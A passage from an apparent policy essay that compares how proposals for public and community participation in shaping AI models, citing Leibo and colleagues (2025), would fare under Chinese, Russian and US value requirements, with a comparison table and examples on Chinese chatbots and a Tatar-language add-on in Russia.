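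In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) want to divide decisions among users, developers, platforms and regulators. Under their proposal, communities could shape their own AI within "broader societal constraints". If a state's value requirement were strict, those constraints could cover nearly everything a dissenting community wants to change.

| Proposal | China | Russia | United States |
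|---|---|---|---|
| The public writes a model's principles | Lawful only for principles that fit the official values | Lawful within the speech laws, but a model with official status must also pass the values check | Lawful |
| Communities train their own additions | Possible for internal use, but a public service must meet the value requirement | Lawful within the speech laws, unless a use is reserved for approved models | Lawful, though an agency may decline to buy them |
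| A public body offers balanced election advice | Lawful only without forbidden political positions | Lawful only without positions that the speech laws forbid | Lawful, and a neutral design would fit the purchasing rules |

Participation could still improve lawful Chinese services. Residents could decide how a chatbot explains medical choices or which dialects it should support, but they could not vote to include arguments for ending one-party rule. Anyone who organised a public campaign for such a change would risk punishment.

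In Russia, the effect of value requirements depends largely on where people use the model. A Tatar organisation could train an add-on that makes an open-weight model explain the case for more teaching in Tatar, and publish it without taking the values test. If the government reserved school software for approved models, Tatar pupils couldn't use the modified model in class unless it had official status.
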